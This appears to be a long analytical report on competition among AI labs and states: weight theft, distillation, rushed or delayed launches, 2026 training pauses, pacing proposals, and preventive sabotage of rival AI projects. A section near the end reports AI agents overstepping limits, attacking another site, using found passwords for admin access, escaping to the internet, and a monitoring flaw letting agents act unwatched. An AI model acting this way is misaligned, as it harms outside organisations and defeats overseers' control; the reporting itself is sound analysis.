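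If the lab trains the model at once and improves its security alongside, the thief can expect to gain about 21 days on average. If the lab finishes the security work first, the figure is about 11 days. Waiting therefore makes competitive sense only if it sets the lab back by less than about 10 days. (This leaves out the harm that criminals or a hostile state could do with a stolen model, which may matter far more than the lost lead.)

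Anthropic made a choice of this kind in the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It had put off pretraining a new model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, to protect the weights from theft. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later put the delay at six weeks or more and gave better alignment as a second reason. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

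Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the delay sets the lab back much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the lab's other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimate is of when capabilities will arrive, which is only a rough guide to Anthropic's place among its rivals. But if the competitive setback is similarly small, the wait would easily be worthwhile in the example above.

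The best-documented thefts of this period involved secrets other than a frontier model's weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was involved with Chinese companies. Jones (2026) points out that this was ordinary theft by an insider, and that the law on copying a model through its outputs remains unsettled. American labs also accuse engineers who leave for domestic rivals of theft. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok model after accepting a job at OpenAI.

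Anthropic expects insiders to remain a problem. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, its prospectus includes the risks that spies might get jobs under false identities and that employees might be pressured to hand over data.

There are many more accusations of copying. TokenFeed reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day, which fits the idea that exposure to copying rises sharply at release.

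Anthropic could see the accounts and their questions, but not how the Chinese labs used the answers or how much they helped. It also had a political interest in the matter. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged Washington not to make it easier for China to catch up. The Decoder reports that the paper named distillation and access to American chips as the reasons Chinese labs were still close behind.

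According to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei doesn't consider distillation a serious commercial threat to Anthropic. He worries more that a copy would acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun to share methods for stopping distillation, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article. Companies that compete this hard would be unlikely to cooperate unless they thought the copying did real damage.

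### ChatGPT and Google's code red

By November 2022, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and planned to release it early the next year. The New York Times later reported that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. OpenAI's staff therefore quickly turned an older model into a chatbot, ChatGPT, and released it on 30 November.

The executives were right that rivals could do this. Anthropic had finished training an early version of Claude that summer, and Google had developed a conversational model called LaMDA. But both companies were holding back, Anthropic partly because it didn't want to start a race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. OpenAI had therefore probably overestimated how soon its rivals would release their chatbots. But ChatGPT's success also pushed both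 companies to act, so nobody can say when they would have released them without it.

Google feared that people would ask chatbots the questions they had been typing into its search engine. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that the company's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said he had not issued one himself, though others might have used the phrase in emails.

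Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Microsoft moved roughly when Google expected, but its chatbot won few of Google's users. Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. Google had greatly overestimated how quickly it could lose its main business. Its hurry to add AI to its products might explain some of the later growth, but most users stayed in 2023, when search had changed little for them.

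### OpenAI's code red

Three years later the roles reversed. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. At the start of December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red in an internal memo that soon leaked. He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising and shopping tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, reportedly earlier than planned.

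On the same day, Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than he had feared. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and about 900 million by February 2026. Gemini was also growing quickly, but apparently more by attracting new users than by taking ChatGPT's.

The evidence suggests that Altman correctly identified Google as a serious competitor but overestimated the immediate danger. He did have good reason to reassure investors, however, and a rival can harm a company by slowing its growth even if its user numbers keep rising. The alarm did OpenAI less harm than Google's had done to Google, since in January OpenAI announced plans to test advertising, only weeks after postponing it.

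### Launches brought forward and held back

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In a 2025 lawsuit over their teenage son's suicide, his parents alleged that Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google, cutting months of safety testing to a week. Google presented a similar talking assistant the next day. If the allegation is true, OpenAI predicted its rival's timing correctly, which was easy because Google had published the conference date.

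In January 2025, Altman said that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks. Ten days later, after DeepSeek had released R1, he wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after that. DeepSeek may have affected what Altman said about the launch more than its date.

Anthropic made the clearest decision to wait. It first planned to release Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in February 2026. In April it gave a preview to about 50 partner organisations so that they could repair their software, and in June it made a model of the same class generally available. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

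Anthropic was right about OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 made a similar leap in cyber skills that month. Anthropic was less accurate about developers further behind, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still much weaker at cyberattacks in July.

Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If Mythos was ready in February, Anthropic was about two months ahead of GPT-5.5's release, and the wait used up that entire lead. But the size of the lead is uncertain. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* describes a calculation that put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, and an objection that the calculation meant little.

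Caution may not have been the only reason for the wait. Mythos was expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its other models. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raised the possibility that the talk of danger was partly cover for a shortage of computing power. Limited access also made the model harder to copy. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered.

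The evidence covers a handful of decisions by three companies, and what we know about their motives comes from leaks, lawsuits and the executives themselves. Reporters ask about rivals when a launch seems rushed, but, as with preventive wars, no one keeps a list of the times when a lab felt threatened and kept to its schedule. We therefore can't say how often fear of a rival changes a timetable.

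### The pauses of 2026

A pause is a more direct test of a lab's beliefs about its rivals, because stopping gives them time to catch up. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The table also includes OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model and a delay at Anthropic.

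| What the lab stopped or delayed | When | Some rival releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash (21 August) |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November), Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
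| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | From November until at least January | Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic said in November it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

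OpenAI's two training pauses in the third quarter don't seem to have hurt it much at first. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% that quarter, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing by the company's standards. He thinks Anthropic struggled against its competitors, partly because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. OpenAI was therefore gaining on its main rival despite the pauses.

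But customers in September were using models that OpenAI had trained months earlier. The company presented another model, GPT-6 Sol, while its September pause was apparently under way. Any damage from the interruptions should show in the models of early 2027, but by then it will be mixed with the effects of several other causes.

There is little sign that rivals rushed to take advantage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, too soon for the incident to have prompted the release. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker, and must have spent months preparing so many. The labs normally release models so often that almost any pause by one will coincide with another's launch.

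Anthropic's delay is harder to assess because it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The article accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risks. The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as costly.

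### Pausing only with a lead

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it will no longer pause for this reason if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that if one careful lab pauses, the only effect may be to put less careful labs in front. But the leading American labs are usually close together, as Amodei says, so the exception would usually apply. It is least likely to apply when one lab is far ahead, which is also when competition gives that lab the least reason to take risks.

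The policy also makes a safety decision depend on an estimate of rivals' progress that nobody can make reliably. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had shipped. Suppose two equal labs each have a private model three months ahead of the one they sell. If each compares its private model with the other's public one, both will think they are three months ahead. If each suspects the other of hiding six months of progress, both will think they are three months behind. Both might decide to pause in the first case, and neither would in the second, although their real positions are the same.

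Organisational interests probably push labs towards the second assumption. A lab that wants to keep training can justify doing so by saying it isn't sure of its lead, and no outsider can prove otherwise.

So far Anthropic has been somewhat more cautious than its policy requires. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only with the rest of the industry. Yet the company was already delaying its next model on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. These steps are all short compared with a lead of a few months, so they don't show what the company would do if safety required a long stop.

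### The price of a year

Amodei made a more ambitious proposal in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was advancing faster than the work needed to make it safe, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time well.

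No lab could gain that much time by acting alone. If a lab with a lead of L months stops for T months and its rivals keep their usual pace, it ends up T − L months behind. A lab with a four-month lead could therefore stop for four months before its rivals caught up. If it stopped for a year, it would be eight months behind and could no longer influence how others build the most advanced models. Slowing down would also use up the four-month lead, in eight months at half the lab's usual speed or sixteen months at three-quarters speed.

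The result depends on who else stops:

| Who stops for a year | Lead over the nearest lab that carries on | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One American lab | 4 months | 8 months behind |
| All American labs | 7 months, the average lead over China since 2023 | 5 months behind |
| All American labs | 12 months, the top of the range Amodei gives | Level |
| All leading labs, including Chinese ones | None carries on | Unchanged |

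If Chinese labs slowed to half speed once they had no leader to follow, the American labs in the second row would end the year about two and a half months behind instead of five. They would still be behind, even after the shorter of the two delays Amodei had in mind.

Amodei asks for coordination, so the arithmetic doesn't refute him. Under his three-step plan, labs would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally try to reach agreements with China. He insists that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime, and supports tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

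Those controls would have to lengthen the American lead considerably. TokenFeed reports that in the more hopeful of two scenarios in Anthropic's paper on 2028, the United States closes the gaps in its export rules and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. The United States doesn't have that lead yet, and a slowdown of a year or two that China didn't join would use up all of it.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would allow. He wants American labs to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious, and then to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would have the labs resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that America's lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if what matters is whether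 China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If he is right, the table overstates the cost of a long pause.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models AI competition as a game between a leader and a laggard. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the outcome depends on the gap between the two, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips is not enough to stop it. That would make sharing evidence of danger with China more useful than Amodei's emphasis on export controls suggests. But a two-player model leaves out competition among the American labs, and fewer chips could still make a sprint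 too slow to matter.

Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without either government's support, the labs could agree on common practices but would struggle to enforce a limit on each other, and would find it even harder to enforce one on a rival abroad.

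A shorter delay that binds every American lab is less risky. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A lab that waited alone could lose most of a lead of a few months, but a law that applied to all of them wouldn't necessarily change their order. Lifland estimates that the law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. If Chinese labs didn't slow down, the longer delay would erase more than half of a seven-month lead. The law would therefore reduce the labs' exposure to each other while increasing America's exposure to China.

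### The labs' own agents

Both of OpenAI's halts followed incidents with its own agents, not moves by competitors. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access and then collected more passwords.

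Britain's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal safeguards and found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

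A lab that thinks of security mainly as keeping rivals out may overlook this danger, because the AI agents are already inside and need access to computers to do their work. A spy could use many of the weaknesses that an agent finds, so the time Anthropic is spending to protect its next model's weights should help with both problems.

The number of disclosed incidents is not good evidence, though, that agents are more dangerous to a lab than spies. Labs run the agents on their own machines, record what the agents do, and searched those records carefully after July. But a competent spy tries to leave no trace, and a lab that discovers a theft may have reasons not to announce it.

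## Could fear of a rival's AI lead a state to strike early?

A country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, might use it to help build superintelligence, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all such work. A government that expected this to leave it powerless against its rival might try to destroy the rival's data centres first. There is no public evidence that any state has attacked another for this reason, so the debate rests on theory, comparisons with nuclear weapons and a few exercises.

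### Beliefs that raise the pressure

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines which beliefs would push leaders towards a preventive attack. The AI newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in its framework. Leaders would consider the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival was inevitable anyway. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands by a stronger rival as conflict, which matches Fearon's point that a declining state may fear the peace more than an attack.

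For fear of a rival's AI to lead to an early strike, the expected shift in power has to be large, fast and lasting. Leaders might expect a large shift, for instance, if they think AGI will cause explosive economic growth and give its owner a decisive military advantage. The shift has to be fast enough that the other side has no time to adapt. It also has to last. If a follower could match the leader after seven months, as Chinese labs have done on average since 2023, the advantage might be gone before the leader had built any new weapons. Clark notes that the pressure to strike is also much lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies do.

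Burdette and Demelash rate the probability of war as low in absolute terms, and the published version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion. War is unlikely because leaders would have to hold several beliefs at once. Suppose they would attack only if they thought that AGI would shift power decisively, that force could stop it, that they could avoid a ruinous war, and that conflict would come later anyway. To use invented figures, if each belief has a 40% chance of taking hold, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is under 3%. But the risk could change quickly, because a single dramatic event could strengthen several of the beliefs together. At 80% each, the chance of all four is 41%.

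They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This makes sense in their framework, because a state that already has AGI knows that it works and might be able to use it to make an attack cheaper or more precise. A state without AGI would have to rely on a forecast to attack a rival that may already be stronger. Still, the closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

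Clark concludes that when advisers tell government leaders that AI could transform the world, the leaders may take its dangers seriously, but they also acquire one of the beliefs that make an attack more likely.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the fear of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and that expecting this should deter every state from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could start with covert operations to spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to be more open about their projects and to allow inspections, so that nobody attacks by mistake.

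In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and assigns a probability to each. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's probability, given the claims above it |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage then delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
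| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also give a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, which would be an extremely dangerous crisis even if it stopped short of war. The three probabilities are one researcher's judgements. If all three are 10 points too high, the chance that MAIM works is 15%, and if all three are 10 points too low, it is 39%.

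Critics doubt that the sabotage would work. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that a handful of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States and set American AI back by years. But China would have to start a nuclear exchange to prevent a danger that had not yet arrived.

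Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side keeps threatening to strike first. A country that could reach superintelligence before its rival attacked would have a reason to hurry, because superintelligence might let it prevent the attack.

### Knowing when to act

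The most common objection is that nobody could tell when to carry out the threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* starts from the principle that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line. Wildeford similarly argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event, while AI progress has no such moment. The United States could build slightly larger data centres and train slightly larger models each month, and no single step would seem worth a war. In the earlier example, a slow enough decline likewise meant that no single year's loss justified fighting.

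Sabotage is also hard to time. Suppose automated AI research would turn a small American lead into an overwhelming one in 12 months. If China needs three months to notice, three to confirm the evidence and decide, and two to carry out the sabotage, it has four months to spare. If research goes twice as fast, China acts two months too late. If research goes much more slowly, China may be able to keep up without attacking. The threat of sabotage is therefore useful only at intermediate speeds, and the speed of research is one of the things China would know least about.

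Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would probably threaten dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone approved of the idea, so it is better to make those threats more stable. This is a reasonable argument for reducing the risk of accidents, but a government can't use it to judge when it has waited long enough.

Delaney collects two answers that address timing more directly. First, vague threats can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never responded. Second, a saboteur can start with a small attack. A Chinese cyberattack would show the United States that it was close to China's limit and leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

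Vagueness probably makes a country more cautious about racing, but it also makes mistakes more likely. NATO can see a jet cross a border, but a rival's AI capability is harder to judge. Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differed by months even though anyone could test the model, and an intelligence agency would be judging models it might never have used. Sabotage that starts small might also not work as a warning, because training runs fail for many ordinary reasons and a lab might not realise it had been attacked.

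### Which period is most dangerous?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on when conflict is most likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states know little about each other's abilities or intentions and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer, because it would shorten that period and give both sides similar expectations. Once AGI arrived, it might also improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

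Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He argues that companies already cut corners on safety and security to keep up with each other, and that the consequences will get worse as their models become more capable. He worries about accidents and misuse as well as war, and warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

Kreps and Brundage's disagreement about the risk of war depends partly on whether racing would raise the yearly risk enough to outweigh the benefit of a shorter ambiguous period. Suppose that period lasts ten years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, or almost 10% in total. Cutting it to three years reduces the total to 3% if the yearly risk stays the same. If the rush raises the yearly risk to 4%, the total becomes almost 12%. On these invented figures, Kreps is right if the yearly risk during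 the race is no more than about 3.3%. She also assumes that the race would be open, but the competitive pressure Brundage describes gives labs and governments more reason to hide their progress.

James Fearon thinks both sides would still be vulnerable to nuclear weapons after AGI arrived. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons using a plan it could never test in realistic conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and an AI-assisted attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, three warheads survive, and if the failures are unrelated, the chance that none survives is about 5%. Bunn and Tsipis gave a similar reason in 1983 for doubting that Soviet leaders would dare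 to attack American silos.

If Fearon is right, no AI lead would let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, which removes the best reason for preventive war. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within. His argument is strongest for countries with large, well-protected arsenals and much weaker for those without nuclear weapons, whose leaders might have good reason to fear a neighbour with far better AI.

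But leaders may not believe Fearon. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could provoke an attack. American fears of a window of vulnerability around 1980 rested on the same kind of mistake, though no war followed.

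*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would strike early. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. On this view, the complacency that leads governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI also makes preventive war less likely.

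But Rendall and colleagues think this could change quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let Soviet missiles stay in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if it became clear that the rival's best AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

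This is the opposite of Kreps's argument, because clear evidence of a rival's progress could make an attack more likely. Both views can be right if the evidence shows different things. A state should be reassured to learn that a rival's programme is far from success, and alarmed to learn that it is about to succeed. An open race would reveal both kinds of evidence.

Mazarr doubts there will be one decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to produce weapons or economic gains. He also reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, leaders will have no obvious moment at which to strike. But if AI research itself speeds up sharply, the steps could come too close together for a rival to treat them as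 gradual.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence about how officials might reason. It summarises six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants had to advise the American president and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

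Participants therefore had to judge technical claims they could not easily check. They debated what was slowing American companies, and often recommended investment and looser energy regulations. Some suggested giving the labs access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

Participants all had the same 12-month figure for China but still disagreed about how much time was left to respond, much as the 2027 date settled little in the debate over Taiwan. Their answers depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought it would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously participants considered measures that could help American AI but destabilize relations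 with China.

Participants also differed over which danger mattered more. Those mainly worried about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

Such exercises are good for finding out which assumptions shape people's advice and which questions a government cannot answer, but not how likely a war is. Even if none of the six groups had recommended an attack, the true rate among such groups could be almost 40%, because at that rate about one set of six in 20 would include no recommendation to attack. All six runs also shared the premises of a scenario the designers chose. Participants began with intelligence that China had set itself a 12-month goal, whereas the hardest part of a real crisis may be deciding whether to believe such a report.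 Like the participants in Quek's experiments, they had little to lose if they were wrong.

The results are also weak evidence of how China's leaders would respond to an American lead. An exercise with Chinese officials would be more useful, although they might behave differently if they expected Americans to read its results.

### Promises of restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their existence, which could make preventive war less attractive to them. Patell and Guest call using AI in this way "trampling". A rival's fear of being trampled could cause a war even if it was mistaken, so they don't assume that the United States will be able to trample anyone.

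An American promise not to dominate other countries faces the usual commitment problem, and AI makes it worse in two ways. First, the promise has to hold when the United States is much more powerful than it is today, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose that by breaking the promise now, the country would gain 3 from domination and lose 5 in reputation. The promise is credible now, but it would no longer be credible if AI raised the gain to 50 and the loss stayed the same. Second, governments and people change, which is the type shift problem. A rival might trust the current American president and still worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to anyone who held it.

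Public pledges are weak by themselves because an aggressive government could make the same pledge as a peaceful one, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if they thought the country had gained from it.

Patell and Guest think other measures could do more. The United States could write respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI models behave, or change who can authorise military uses of AI. Stronger measures would make trampling difficult or impossible, but some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Rivals would also need a way to confirm that the rules in a secret military model matched the ones they had seen.

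Reassuring a rival is easier if the rival is uncertain. Suppose that China would attack only if it put its risk of being trampled above 10%. If it sees a 50% chance that a decisive AI advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to trample China, the total risk is 12.5%. American promises need only cut the last figure to 40% to bring the total down to 10%. But if China were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the promises would have to cut the last figure from 50% to 10%. They would be least effective when the American lead was most obvious and China had most reason to attack.

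A more reliable approach would be to give up the power itself, as Chadefaux suggested for armies and navies. In AI, this could mean keeping the leading countries level, or agreeing not to build superintelligence. Patell and Guest mention both options but do not study them. Giving up a lead would reassure China more than a promise would, but it would require more trust from Americans, who would want to know that China was not using the time to overtake them.

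### Making an attack pointless

A state can make itself more resilient without its rival's trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop defences against new military uses of AI, rather than count on winning the AI race or try to slow it down. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops.

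Spreading computing power over more sites would make a large difference. If a country's AI computing is divided equally among five data centres, an attacker that destroys three removes 60% of it. If it is divided among 50, the same attack removes 6%. By the earlier formula relating computing power to lag, losing 60% sets a country back by almost five months and losing 6% sets it back by about ten days. A rival would have little reason to risk a war for ten days. (This ignores repairs, as well as the extra cost of dividing a training run among distant sites.)

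However, protecting data centres does not reassure a country that mainly fears its rival will pull ahead. It may even increase that fear by making the rival harder to stop. Defence against AI-enabled weapons, the other half of the Rideout strategy, matters more here, because a country that could defend itself would have less to fear from coming second. It is uncertain how well such defences would work, because nobody yet knows what weapons they would have to stop.

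Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects. Delaney notes that a government favouring MAIM would avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what it was doing and sabotage its projects without missiles. It would build its data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. A government that wanted to race would bury and disperse them. Anthropic's decision to delay training to protect its weights from theft fits the second approach better, though the company also has to worry about criminals and commercial rivals.

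### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

Verification replaces guesses about a rival with evidence, but it may not make a disaster less likely. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled technology races in which developers can gain speed by taking less care, and found that knowing a rival's capability can either raise or lower the risk of disaster.

An example simpler than their model shows why. Two developers know which of them is ahead, but the gap is equally likely to be one month or 12 months. Skipping safety tests saves three months, so it can change the winner only if the gap is one month. Each developer skips the tests if it thinks doing so is likely enough to change the winner.

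| How likely it must be that skipping tests will matter | If the gap is unknown | If both know the gap |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | Both always skip the tests | Both skip them only if the gap is one month |
| More than 60% | Neither ever skips them | Both skip them only if the gap is one month |

When the gap is unknown, both put the chance at 50%. In the first row, they are so eager to win that they always skip the tests when uncertain, and accurate information halves the number of dangerous races. In the second row, they stay careful when uncertain, and the same information makes half the races dangerous. Whether inspections help therefore depends on how the two sides behave when they don't know the gap, and on how often the race is close.

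News of a rival's progress in AI can either calm a government or alarm it, so it could lower or raise the risk of an attack on the rival's data centres.

Monitoring AI is also difficult. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as special hardware or watermarks that outsiders can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to important markets.

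This could help to verify limits on military AI, but it would do less about the danger that most worries Rendall and colleagues, an intelligence explosion. One could begin in a company's civilian research, where the models would carry no military markings. Inspectors would have to monitor how much computing power labs were using and how much of their research was done by AI without human help.

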